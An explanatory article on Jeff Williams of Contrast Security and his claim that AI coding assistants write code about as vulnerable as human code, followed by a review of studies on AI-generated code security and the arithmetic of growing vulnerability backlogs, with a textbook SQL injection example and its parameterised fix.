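# Jeff Williams on AI-generated code and software security

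## Who Jeff Williams is and what he says about AI-written code

Jeff Williams is the founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security, an application security company. It helps organisations find, fix and guard against vulnerabilities in their own programs, which are flaws an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. Since 2025 Williams has argued in interviews and talks that AI coding assistants, which write or complete code on request, will not make software safer. He suspects that their code is about as flawed as human code, because the models learned from human code, and he expects the extra volume to overwhelm the people who have to check it. He recommends protecting programs while they run, using the kind of protection Contrast sells.

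### Career and commercial interest

Williams told Hughes (2025), in the podcast episode *The AI-Driven Shift to Runtime AppSec*, that he started hacking in high school in the mid-1980s, had no plan to work in security, and entered the field through a high-assurance project for the government. He moved into consulting once the internet took off. In 2002 he co-founded Aspect Security, a consultancy that Ernst & Young later bought. He also helped start OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose volunteers publish free guidance and tools. He chaired it for eight years according to the biography Contrast Security published with the podcast, or nine according to his author page on the company's blog.

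His best-known work there is the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the most serious kinds of web application risk, which he and others first wrote in the early 2000s. OWASP's 2026 speaker biography also credits him with WebGoat, a deliberately insecure application for practice, and ASVS, a catalogue of security requirements for testing programs. He has spent much of his career telling developers how to avoid mistakes they still make, which is probably a large part of why he is pessimistic about AI-written code.

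Contrast grew out of what he calls an epiphany about runtime security. Its product, which it calls application detection and response (ADR), puts sensors inside a running program to detect and block attacks. When Pandagle (2025), in *Why Runtime Insight, Not Just Scans, Unlocks Real AppSec Protection*, asked which tools he would recommend to large companies, Williams named the kind his company sells, saying that as a security chief "the first thing I would do is put in ADR".

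Williams seems to have held this belief before AI became part of the sales pitch. Naomi Buckwalter, now a colleague, recalls being a Contrast customer around 2019, two years before GitHub released Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant. This suggests he is sincere. It also means he would be recommending much the same product if assistants had never existed, so his recommendation is weak evidence that he is right about them.

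### How code gets from the keyboard to production

A coding assistant runs on a language model trained on a very large amount of existing code. A developer types a comment or the first lines of a function, the model predicts what is likely to come next, and the developer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. In *Building secure applications in the age of AI agents*, Philippaerts distinguishes copilots, which complete code as the developer types, from assistants, which carry out a task on demand, and agents, which work towards a goal. An agent can read a whole project, change many files, run the tests and hand over finished work. The security company Veracode (2026) estimates that AI writes roughly half of all newly committed code.

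A code change usually goes through the same steps whether a person or an AI wrote it. The author submits it as a "pull request", a proposal to merge the change into the shared code, and a colleague reads it. Automated tools check it too. Static analysis examines the source code without running it, some scanners attack a test copy of the program from outside, and others compare its open-source libraries against lists of known vulnerabilities. Somebody then has to triage the findings, which means deciding which are real and which matter. Those the team cannot fix at once join the organisation's backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities. The program then goes into production, where real users and attackers can reach it.

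Scanning mostly takes computer time. Williams thinks the system breaks at review, triage and repair, which have traditionally required people.

For years the industry's advice has been to "shift left", or move security checks closer to when code is written, when mistakes should be easier to correct. Williams dismisses this advice. In *Conquering Castle Envy* (Williams, 2025), a talk to an OWASP chapter in Los Angeles that August, he asked the audience which of four statements is true: that shifting security left improves outcomes, that the Earth is the centre of the universe, that life springs from inanimate matter, or that bumps on the head reveal personality.

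### A vulnerability in one line of code

SQL injection is an attack in which text typed by a user changes the meaning of a database query. It is also one of the oldest problems in the field. Suppose a login page has to look up a name and password in a database. Programs put such questions to databases in a language called SQL, and the simplest way to write the question is to join pieces of text:

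```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
        "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
```

This works for anyone who types an ordinary name. An attacker types `admin' --` instead and leaves the password empty. The database then receives:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'admin' --' AND password = ''
```

The quotation mark after "admin" closes the name early, and in most databases two hyphens start a comment, so the database ignores the rest of the line. The password check has gone, and the attacker is in as the administrator. The parameterised form avoids this:

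```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?"
database.execute(query, [name, password])
```

Here the database gets the command with two gaps in it, and the values separately. It treats the values as plain data, so it looks for a user named `admin' --` and finds none. (A real system would also store passwords in scrambled form.) Williams's rule, as he put it on the podcast, is that "no user data should ever change the meaning of your queries".

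The two versions behave identically for honest users, so a developer who tests the page by logging in will see both succeed. This is a large part of why the first kind survives in so much published code, and so in the models' training data. A model can also copy the flaw from the project it is working in. In *Copilot amplifies insecure codebases by replicating vulnerabilities*, the security company Snyk let Copilot work in a project that already contained one query with this flaw. Copilot suggested another query joined together in the same way, leaving the project with two SQL injection vulnerabilities. This is a single demonstration, from a company that sells tools for finding such flaws. It still matters for Williams's argument because he talks only about training data, and cleaner training data might not help much in a project whose existing code is insecure.

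### What Williams has said, and when

Williams makes his main statement about AI-written code in *How AI-generated code impacts application layer security*, a five-minute Contrast Security video. The video is undated but probably from early 2025, because Jake Milstein, who interviews Williams for the company, mentions Veracode's 2025 report on the state of software security as something from the past week. Milstein cites the research firm IDC's finding that 91 percent of organisations use AI to help write code, and asks whether that code is more secure. "Well, no," Williams says. He refers to studies without naming any, and adds, "I suspect it's roughly equivalent to code that humans create." This does not surprise him, given what the models learned from, and he expects little improvement "in the foreseeable future".

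In that answer, Williams reports other people's findings and adds a guess, which he labels as one. The findings vary more than he makes it sound; Philippaerts says in summary that it depends on who you ask. As for the guess, the training-data explanation gives good reason to expect flaws in AI-written code, but it does not determine their rate. A model's rate could fall below the human rate if its developer selected better examples or trained it further to prefer parameterised queries, and could rise above it if the developer was careless. Veracode reports an average security pass rate of 56 percent across more than 100 models, where a pass means the code did not contain the vulnerability being tested for. That figure alone does not show how people would have done on the same tasks.

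A speaker in the video then imagines an AI that makes mistakes half as often but writes twice as much code, leaving the same number of vulnerabilities as before. The transcript attributes the whole passage to Williams, but it reads like a question and an answer, so it is unclear who made this point. Williams evidently accepts it. He goes on to say that AI-assisted coding is "here to stay" because "the productivity gains are just too big to ignore", and that security teams will have to get used to "drinking from an even bigger fire hose".

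By his August talk, Williams was presenting AI-powered developers and AI-powered attackers together on a slide about how the game had changed. In September he told Pandagle that, according to a Contrast study, teams find 17 new vulnerabilities per application each month and fix 11, so each application's backlog grows by six a month. He was describing security programmes in general and did not blame AI assistants for the growing backlog.

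Contrast also sells an AI agent, SmartFix, which writes repairs for vulnerabilities and submits them as pull requests. In the same interview, Williams praised these repairs as precise and accurate, which sits oddly with the video. So he does think AI can write secure code under some conditions. In the podcast, which Hughes released on 7 November 2025, he explained that AI is only as good as the data it gets, and that Contrast's sensors supply data from the running application, such as which libraries it uses and what other defences are in place. An AI that sees only source code lacks that context, and he thought it would probably make the problem of false alarms worse. His position is coherent, but it also makes trust in AI depend on customers installing Contrast's sensors.

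He states most bluntly on the podcast that nobody can secure everything before release. Security chiefs tell him the flaws would stop if developers did their jobs, which he calls absurd. "There is no try harder," he says. Supermarkets and banks put much of their money into monitoring and response rather than aiming for perfect security in advance. He objects to companies that rely on static analysis and have little else in production, but not to developers running it early on.

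Williams discussed AI that finds vulnerabilities in Techstrong TV's *AI Can Find Every Vulnerability* (2026), an interview of 17 April, just after Anthropic presented Mythos, a model that is good at this. He called the progress real but was doubtful about the economics. He had seen estimates that put the cost near that of a human tester, or 40 to 50 times that of conventional tools, and said, "I don't know if that's going to change that much." He argued that finding more flaws would help little when fixing one takes six months on average. He added that the average application still has 25 to 30 vulnerabilities, the same number as when he and his colleagues wrote the Top 10 in 2002.

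He gave no source for that last figure, and it does not support his claim of a flood. If the number of flaws per application has not changed since 2002, then several years of coding assistants had not changed it by the spring of 2026. The flood could still be real if companies now run many more applications, or if the added flaws are too recent to show up in the average.

In the Techstrong TV interview, Williams introduced a more hopeful idea, "dark software factories", where AI takes a specification and returns a finished, tested application a few hours later with no person involved. He said these did not yet work perfectly, but he was sure they would come. He sees an opportunity to have AI do the design work that security teams never get round to, such as threat modeling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how), and to feed the results into the specification. He had made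 a similar case days earlier in Cybersecurity Today's *AI-Powered AppSec, OWASP Origins, and Anthropic's "Mythos" Model* (2026), where he wanted such factories to produce evidence that the software is secure and to keep monitoring it at runtime. In the 2025 video he expected AI-written code to stay about as bad as human-written code, but a year later he thought it could become a good deal better if somebody builds security into the process.

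Williams sounded more pessimistic about attackers as the summer went on. In late August, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) quoted him on the race to find and fix flaws before attackers do: "AI ended that race, and defenders lost it." He said attackers now turn vulnerabilities into working exploits within hours, while an average critical fix takes weeks or months. He had sounded much less worried in April, although he was then talking mainly about the cost of discovery. The occasion also matters, because the August quotation accompanied a new Contrast report. The page promoting that report, *AppSec Overflow 2026* (Contrast Security, 2026), quotes him as saying that AI "has changed the math" of application security. In both remarks he is talking about the speed of attack, not about whether AI assistants write worse code than people do.

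### What other people said

Several statements that fit Williams's case and are easily mistaken for his come from others. As early as April 2023, *Generative AI in Application Development* (Vaas, 2023), by Contrast's senior content marketing manager, attributed the training-data argument to David Lindner, then the company's chief information security officer. Milstein wrote on Contrast Security's blog that the challenge is "velocity, not code quality", and the marketing team wrote a companion post about a "speed paradox". On the November podcast, Hughes, the host, said that developers implicitly trust AI-generated code, and Buckwalter said that it makes no difference to ADR whether AI wrote the code faster.

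Williams speaks of AI in general and doesn't single out GitHub Copilot in any of these statements. Contrast Security's glossary entry *AI code security* does name Copilot, and it recommends ADR "no matter who or what generated the code".

Williams has not set his argument out in full in any one place. Assembled from the interviews and talks, it is a chain of four steps:

1. Assistants learned from human code, which is full of vulnerabilities, so the code they write has about as many.
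2. They write faster than people do, and companies will not give up the gain in productivity, so more vulnerabilities arrive each month.
3. The people who review, triage and fix code were already falling behind, and cannot absorb the increase.
4. Vulnerable code will therefore keep reaching production, and organisations have to detect and block attacks there, inside the running program.

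## Whether assistants write less secure code than people do

Williams cited no studies for his guess that AI-written code is "roughly equivalent" to human code, but researchers published many relevant ones between 2021 and 2026. Most measure how often models write vulnerable code without giving people the same tasks, so they are better evidence for his explanation than for his comparison.

### How a model comes to write an insecure line

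Suppose a developer working on the login page described earlier types a comment asking for a function that looks up a user. The assistant could write either the vulnerable query or the parameterised one. Copilot's model generates the most likely continuation based on its training data, as Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues explain in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). The most likely code need not be the safest. If most similar functions in the training data build the query by joining text together, the model will tend to do the same.

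Those examples come mainly from public repositories. One training set, The Stack, holds six terabytes of source code in 358 programming languages, according to *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Vetting all of that for vulnerabilities seems impractical. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) points out that people may later find vulnerabilities in code that looks secure today, so any vetting would also go out of date. When Pearce and colleagues had Copilot write code to store passwords, it often used MD5, an old scrambling method that no longer protects them.

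Companies then compare their models largely on whether the code works. HumanEval, a popular test, has 164 Python programming problems and scores a model on whether its code gives the right output. Such a test scores both versions of the login query equally. Ji and colleagues suspect that these benchmarks encourage developers to put function ahead of security in training.

People who ask for code usually describe the feature they want and say nothing about attackers. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially crafted one write files outside its own directory. Someone who tries it on a few normal files will find nothing wrong.

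The code already in the project may matter most. Snyk showed Copilot copying a flawed query in a single case, but Pearce and colleagues had tested the same thing more systematically. With an ordinary prompt, 6 of Copilot's 25 completions contained an SQL injection vulnerability. When the researchers added a safe database function elsewhere in the file, none of the 18 completions were vulnerable. When they added a vulnerable function instead, 17 of 18 were. The samples are small and come from a 2021 preview of Copilot, but no other change the team made to the prompt had an effect that large.

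Vulnerable AI-written code may also lead later models to write vulnerable code. Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* that such code ends up in public projects, where it can become training data for the next model. This is plausible but hard to check, because companies disclose little about their training data.

### What can break the link

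Asking the 2021 Copilot for secure code did not work. When Pearce and colleagues put the words "in a secure manner" in the comment, 10 of 25 completions were vulnerable, up from 6. Newer agents do respond to such requests. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) either told agents which type of weakness to avoid or had them identify the risk themselves. The code became more secure, but the share of tasks with working code fell by about 7 percentage points.

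Specific feedback seems to work better than general requests. Fu and colleagues asked Copilot Chat to repair flawed snippets, and its plain "fix" command repaired 19.3 percent of the security issues. When they included warnings from static analysis tools, it repaired up to 55.5 percent. This supports Williams's view that AI is only as good as the data it gets, although the useful data here came from source-code scanners, which he thinks companies rely on too heavily.

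Model developers can also intervene earlier, during training. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) cites previous work in which removing low-quality functions from the training data improved the code a model generated. Wu and colleagues list further methods, including fine-tuning on selected code changes and reinforcement learning that rewards the model for secure code, which HumanEval does not measure.

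Training data alone does not seem to determine whether a model writes secure code. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) attributes insecure output partly to the thousands of SQL queries in public code that are built by string concatenation, and argues that models learn what is common rather than what is correct. Yet in the same test, models avoided SQL injection 82 percent of the time. Safe queries may have become common enough in the training data for models to learn them, or later training may have taught models to prefer them.

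### What the early tests of Copilot found

Pearce and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests of the security of Copilot's code, in the summer Copilot appeared. They wrote 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program that a naive completion could easily make vulnerable. Most drew on a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, an American non-profit. The team asked Copilot for up to 25 completions per scenario, which gave 1,689 usable programs. They checked each program for the weakness its scenario targeted, either with GitHub's CodeQL scanner or by reading the code, and found that about 40 percent were vulnerable.

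The rate depended heavily on the type of weakness, so a different choice of scenarios would have changed the overall rate. In the scenarios about path traversal, where an attacker tricks a program into opening files it should not, 60 percent of completions were vulnerable, compared with 19 percent for cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants a malicious script in a page that others will view.

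Ji and colleagues at CSET later gave five models the same prompts and found bugs, many of them potentially exploitable, in almost half of the resulting snippets. They too chose prompts likely to produce insecure code, and they say the result applies only to that narrow test.

Fu and colleagues instead studied code from real projects, searching GitHub for snippets whose comments or project descriptions credited Copilot, CodeWhisperer or Codeium. Static analysis of 733 snippets found security weaknesses in 29.5 percent of the Python ones and 24.2 percent of the JavaScript ones. This sample is closer to everyday use than a laboratory scenario, and the rate is lower. But it includes only code that people labeled as AI-generated, and those people may differ from the many who accept suggestions without noting it. The study also had no matched set of human-written snippets, so it can't show whether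 29.5 percent is unusually bad.

### Veracode's tests and the newer agents

Veracode has run the longest series of tests on newer models. It gives each model 80 functions to complete, five for every combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of vulnerability. A comment describes what each function should do without mentioning security, and the function can be written either safely or unsafely. Veracode then checks the code for the vulnerability with its own static analysis tool. Security Today reported in *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) that 45 percent of the results failed this check in the 2025 round, which covered more than 100 models.

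The spring 2026 update added models such as GPT-5.1 and 5.2, Gemini 3, and Claude 4.5 and 4.6, and the average pass rate was still 55 percent. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), Veracode tested 11 more models, which brought the average to 56 percent. According to the company's July announcement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max lowest, at 50. Of the four languages, Python had the highest pass rate, at 63 percent, and Java the lowest, at 30. Veracode guesses that models have learned from too much Java code written before modern security practice, which would fit Williams's explanation.

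The 56 percent covers every model since the programme began, so it would change slowly even if new models were much better. New models do not appear to be much better, since six of the 11 scored between 50 and 53 percent. However, Veracode's spring update reported 70 to 72 percent for GPT-5 models using extended reasoning, higher than the top score in the summer. This suggests that working through a problem before answering helps models somewhat. Still, Williams's early-2025 forecast of little improvement has held up reasonably well on this test. The results stop in July 2026, before the newest frontier models came out.

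Veracode's 45 percent figure comes from tasks that were each built around an opportunity to make a particular mistake. Much ordinary code, such as a function that adds up an invoice, offers no such opportunity, so the figure is not the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. It also averages very different results. In the spring update, models passed 82 percent of the SQL injection tasks and 86 percent of those on encryption, but only 15 percent on cross-site scripting and 13 percent on log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's records. If Veracode had tested four other vulnerability types, the average pass rate could have been 80 percent or 20. Pearce and colleagues had found that cross-site scripting was among the vulnerability types Copilot handled better, and a difference that large probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models.

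Veracode also has a commercial interest, since it sells code scanning and its July announcement recommends several of its products as the answer to the problem it describes. It tested models on their own, without the tools, tests and review that surround an agent in real use. Those might make the code more secure.

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published a test of six coding agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. They took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed a function, a whole file, or a large part of the project around each. The agents had to rebuild the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether it resisted a replayed attack. Depending on the agent, 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the solutions worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack on 25.1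 percent of tasks. For every agent, then, about two thirds or more of the working solutions were vulnerable.

Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model helped build the test and also took part in it, though it ranked only in the middle. The team also favoured difficult cases. The test is a convincing and rather alarming measure of whether agents notice a danger nobody has pointed out, but, like Veracode's, it is limited as a guide to the share of flawed code in everyday software.

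### When people and models do the same tasks

In one sense the agent tests do include people, because a human programmer originally wrote each vulnerability in them. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose 186 feature requests that people had first implemented insecurely. The best-performing agent in their tests, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57 percent of the requests and secure, working code for 11.8 percent. The agent's higher security score doesn't show that it writes more secure code than people do, because choosing only requests that people had implemented insecurely set the human score at zero.

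The study most often cited on the assistants' side has the same problem. Asare and colleagues took about 150 places in C and C++ projects where a person had introduced a vulnerability, deleted the code from that point on, and let Copilot continue. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in about 33 percent of cases, wrote the eventual fix in about 25 percent, and wrote something that matched neither in the rest. The researchers concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but they showed only that it does not repeat every human mistake. They did not measure how often Copilot introduces a vulnerability where the human programmer had written safe code, which is also needed to judge who is worse overall.

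Cotroneo and colleagues made a fairer comparison, which they presented at the software reliability conference ISSRE in 2025. They started with more than 500,000 Python and Java functions that people had written for public GitHub projects. For each one, they gave three AI models the function's description and opening line and had them write the rest. They then ran the same security scanner, Semgrep, over all the versions. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, extended the work to C, for a total of 787,562 human functions with their AI counterparts. The share of functions in which the scanner found at least one vulnerability was:

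| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

These rates are far below 45 percent, as one would expect when the tasks are ordinary functions rather than ones designed to invite flaws. All three models did worse than people in Python and Java, although Qwen's Python rate was close enough to fit Williams's phrase "roughly equivalent." The results in C were mixed. People produced more high-severity findings than any of the models, mostly buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Qwen's rate in C was low partly because 16 percent of its functions were empty or malformed, and the scanner could not check those for flaws.

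The kinds of mistake differ too. In Python, the OpenAI model's code had about six times as many findings of command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the machine itself, as the human code (13,419 against 2,243). The counts for SQL injection were similar, with 1,152 findings in the human code and between 1,179 and 1,305 for each of the three models.

The comparison depends on whether findings are counted per function or per line. The AI functions were only about half as long as the human ones, which Improta and colleagues think is probably because the AI functions lacked things like handling for errors and unusual cases. Dividing the findings by the average length gives a rough vulnerability density. In Python, this is about 7 findings per thousand lines for people and 21 for the OpenAI model. In C, it is about 8 for people and 12 for the model, so the human code looks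 better per line even in C. A manager who wants a fixed set of features should probably care about the rate per function, but Williams worries about a flood of extra code, so he has more reason to care about the rate per line.

The comparison could be unfair to either side. The human functions came from popular projects, where other people had probably had time to review and correct them, while the AI versions were first drafts by a model that could not see the rest of the project. Semgrep matches patterns in source code, and attackers cannot exploit every match. About half of the human findings in Python concerned a single issue, poor handling of unusual conditions, which the scanner mostly rates as informational. The models are also old. The OpenAI model used for Python and Java was gpt-3.5-turbo, from 2023, and the one used for C was the small open model gpt-oss-20B.

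Improta and colleagues partly dealt with this last problem by testing Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 of the functions. The scanner found vulnerabilities in 30.2 percent of Claude's versions and 22.7 percent of the human ones. The gap was clear in Python (28.0 against 15.5 percent), borderline in C, and too small to be certain in Java. High-severity findings were about equally common in both sets of Java and C functions. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, so length explains little of the gap. However, the researchers had picked these tasks because earlier AI models had done badly on them, which biases the test against AI, much as Asare and colleagues biased theirs in AI's favour by choosing human mistakes.

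In an earlier experiment, which Fu and colleagues summarise, Sandoval and colleagues got a human baseline another way, by giving some programmers an assistant and others none. The programmers with an assistant made critical security errors at a rate no more than 10 percent above that of the others. That result measures programmers and assistant together, so it leaves out any mistakes by the assistant that the programmers caught and fixed.

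"Roughly equivalent" therefore seems a little generous to the assistants, at least in Python and Java, though it is about right for some models and some flaws. The error doesn't weaken Williams's argument, which depends on AI-written code not being much safer than human code. The only real sign that it might be is in C, where the advantage shrinks or disappears after adjusting for how much less code the models wrote.

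## Why more code can mean more vulnerabilities

The second step in Williams's argument is that if AI-written code is about as flawed as human code, a company that starts writing twice as much code should expect about twice as many vulnerabilities. This is mostly arithmetic, but whether it holds in practice depends on numbers the security industry measures rather badly.

### The arithmetic

The number of new vulnerabilities depends on how flawed the code is and how much of it there is. The backlog then grows by whatever the team does not fix:

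```
new vulnerabilities = vulnerability density × volume of new code
growth of backlog   = new vulnerabilities − vulnerabilities fixed
```

In the example from the Contrast Security video, vulnerability density halves and the amount of code doubles, so the number of new vulnerabilities stays the same. Milstein probably gave the example, since it comes with the question "don't you just end up with more vulnerabilities in the end", and Williams probably answered that the number would not change.

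The second line uses the figures Williams gave Pandagle, 17 vulnerabilities found and 11 fixed per application each month. Either he or the interviewer seems to have swapped the number fixed and the net increase. Contrast Security (2025) had announced in July that teams fix 6 of the 17, which leaves a net increase of 11, and Williams speaks of "net 11 new vulnerabilities per month per app" in CoderLegion's *Devs fix only 6 vulnerabilities monthly while facing 17 new ones*. The table works through the example with both 11 and 6 fixed.

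| Volume of code | Density | New per month | Backlog growth if teams fix 11 | Backlog growth if teams fix 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 34 | 23 | 28 |
| Doubled | Halved | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| Doubled | Cut to about a third | 11 | 0 | 5 |

A company that doubles its code output therefore has to cut its flaw density to about a third of the current level to stop the backlog growing, or to less than a fifth using the July figures. If a model developer halved the flaw density, which would be a considerable achievement, the backlog would still grow as fast as before.

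The calculation rests on two shaky assumptions: that findings rise in proportion to flaws, and that teams fix the same number of findings each month however many arrive.

Findings can rise without any new flaws. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security Report* (2026) says backlogs are growing faster than companies can clear them. The first cause it lists is that companies test more and so discover more, followed by faster releases and more complex applications. Cyentia's summary of the findings, *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), adds that 66 percent of critical vulnerabilities more than a year old are in open-source libraries and other third-party components. A company's own developers did not write those, with or without an AI assistant, although an assistant can add a library.

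Cyentia says that organisations' capacity to fix vulnerabilities has hardly changed, which supports Williams. But it measures capacity as a share of the backlog, and the median organisation fixes about 10 percent each month. If that share held as the backlog grew, the backlog would level off once a tenth of it equalled the number of new vulnerabilities each month. With 17 new vulnerabilities a month, it would level off at 170, and with 34 it would level off at 340. Doubling the code would then double the backlog, which is bad but much better than unlimited growth.

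When Williams talks about his customers, he treats capacity as something teams can increase. He told Pandagle that most teams using Contrast can clear their backlog in a few weeks and keep it at zero, and he told CoderLegion that BMW had "effectively eliminated" its backlog. These are sales claims, but if they are even roughly true, better tools can solve the problem of increasing vulnerabilities before release as well as after it.

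### Whether the figures fit together

These growth rates are hard to reconcile with the 25 to 30 vulnerabilities per application that Williams mentioned to Techstrong TV. An application that gained 6 a month would go from zero to 30 in five months, and one that gained 11 a month would get there in less than three. Many applications are years old, so either the figures count different things or vulnerabilities disappear without anyone fixing them.

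Both are probably true. Contrast's July 2025 announcement gives 30 "serious" vulnerabilities per application. Its 2026 data, as Markovic reports them, show an average of 106 findings in code that companies wrote themselves, 22 of them high or critical. So the 25 to 30 probably refers to serious vulnerabilities, while the 17 new ones a month may be of every severity. Even so, at 6 a month, 106 findings would build up in only 18 months. Companies also delete code, retire whole applications and dismiss findings as false alarms, which may not count as fixes.

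Williams also told Pandagle that the average enterprise has a backlog of 1.1 million vulnerabilities. At 106 per application, an enterprise would need more than 10,000 applications to reach that total, but according to Contrast's own data, organisations with over 5,000 employees have several hundred on average. The backlog is presumably mostly scanner alerts that nobody has checked.

The trend fits Williams's argument less well. Contrast Security promotes its 2026 report with the line "AppSec math is broken, and AI is the reason." Yet serious vulnerabilities per application fell from 30 to 22 between the 2025 and 2026 reports, while AI-written code was becoming routine. Fixes also fell, from 6 a month to 3.4. If 17 new vulnerabilities had kept arriving every month, the average application would have gained well over 100 in a year, even after fixes. Either fewer arrived, or Contrast was counting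 differently or monitoring a different set of applications. Its data do not show a surge of vulnerabilities in the average application.

### How much more code there is

Apiiro, another application security company, has tried to measure both code volume and vulnerabilities. Its *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that developers with AI assistants made three to four times as many commits, or saved sets of changes, as developers without them. Security findings from AI-generated code rose tenfold in six months, to more than 10,000 a month by June 2025. Apiiro describes the sample as several thousand developers across Fortune 50 companies, but SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025) describes it as more than 7,000 developers and 62,000 repositories at a single Fortune 20 company.

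A tenfold rise in findings and a fourfold difference in commits don't contradict Williams's "roughly equivalent". Dividing ten by four doesn't show that AI-written code has two and a half times the vulnerability density, because the commit figure compares people who use assistants with people who do not, while the tenfold rise compares June 2025 with December 2024. If many more developers took up assistants in those six months, findings from AI-written code would have multiplied even at constant density. A commit can also contain one line or a thousand, so the number of commits doesn't measure the amount of code.

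Apiiro's more detailed figures are mixed. Paths to privilege escalation, where a user gains powers they should not have, rose by 322 percent, to about four times as many. Architectural design flaws rose by 153 percent, to about two and a half times as many. Both increases are much closer to the growth in commits than to the headline tenfold increase. Developers with assistants exposed certain cloud credentials nearly twice as often as their colleagues, which could well mean less often per commit. Logic bugs fell by more than 60 percent. These figures fit Williams's equivalence about as well as a higher density of vulnerabilities. Apiiro also sells an AI agent that it recommends as the remedy.

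Anthropic is an extreme case. In an October 2026 securities filing, covered by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, the company reported that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In the worked example, flaw density would have to fall to about a seventieth of its original level to keep the backlog from growing at that volume. Some of the code must be tests or replacements for older code, but no plausible improvement in the model's flaw rate would be enough by itself. The company would also have to change how it checks and fixes code.

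### What volume does to human review

The formula treats vulnerability density as fixed once the code is written, but attackers encounter only the vulnerabilities that survive review. If review gets worse as the amount of code grows, more code also means a higher density of vulnerabilities in production.

Apiiro's data are more persuasive on this point. AI-assisted developers made more commits but opened nearly a third fewer pull requests. If both figures describe the same people, each pull request held roughly four to six times as many commits. Apiiro describes one pull request in which an AI-driven change altered an authorization header, the part of a message that proves who is asking, across several services. Nobody updated one of the services that relied on it, which caused a silent failure that could have exposed internal systems. A reviewer looking at any one file would have had trouble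 spotting the mistake because it was in a file that had not changed.

Idan Plotnik of Apiiro says in Apiiro's *Webinar Recap* (2025) that a company with 10,000 developers now behaves as if it had 30,000 or more, while the number of security staff stays flat. Palo Alto Networks' *An Inside Look into ASPM* names the volume of generated code as the biggest challenge for the teams it covers. A third of security leaders still rely on manual code review before launch, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety*. Apiiro and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and none of this evidence measures how many vulnerabilities reviewers now miss, but it makes Williams's third step, that people cannot absorb the increase, fairly believable.

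### Whether AI can do the checking too

The main reply to Williams is that AI can review and fix code as well as write it. If it speeds up reviewing and fixing as much as writing, the backlog need not grow any faster relative to the amount of code.

Williams says companies already find more vulnerabilities than they can handle. In TechNadu's *Finding More Vulnerabilities Won’t Fix AppSec’s Biggest Challenge*, a 2026 interview, he says that AI tools now report problems faster than people can check them, and that the obstacle "was never discovery. It was trust." Teams need to know which findings matter in their own environment, and he thinks evidence from sensors like Contrast's is the best way to show them. Datadog, which sells monitoring, offers some support for this view. It found that only 18 percent of vulnerabilities labelled critical remain critical after accounting for runtime context.

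He also doubts that using AI to find vulnerabilities is affordable, and estimates that it costs 40 to 50 times as much as conventional tools. On Techstrong TV he compared it to Bitcoin mining, where the easy finds come first and each later one costs more. But he also said there that the vulnerabilities found so far are a tiny fraction of those that exist. If so, discovery has been a bottleneck after all, even if companies could not have handled more discoveries.

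In a test described in Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* (Milstein, May 2026), the company's staff used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to scan an application of 1.8 million lines. The scan cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, an engineer who costs $72 an hour would need nearly a year to triage them, at a total cost of about $128,000. Using a separate agent for each class of vulnerability produced better findings but would have cost $43,000 to $107,000 for the whole application.

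The staff then tried three AI scanners on a smaller application of 50,000 lines, and all three agreed on only 3 of 59 findings, or 5 percent. (The published counts are slightly inconsistent, because 59 distinct findings with 3 shared by all three scanners would require at least 65 reports in total, and the scanners returned 63.) Running the simplest scanner three times on the same code reproduced 17 percent of its findings.

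AI triage was of limited help. When Claude judged 523 of its own findings, it confirmed 1.1 percent and left 73 percent for further analysis. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9 percent. Contrast's engineers reviewed the results and found that half of the remaining findings were false alarms.

These results support Williams, though the test put the AI scanners at a disadvantage in some ways. The applications had already been through years of scanning, penetration tests and bug bounties, which leaves fewer real flaws to find and so raises the share of false alarms. The $128,000 figure also assumes that an engineer reads every finding, including the trivial ones. The two more sophisticated AI scanners did, though, find the two clearest real vulnerabilities in the smaller application, where the code failed to check whether a user was allowed to do something.

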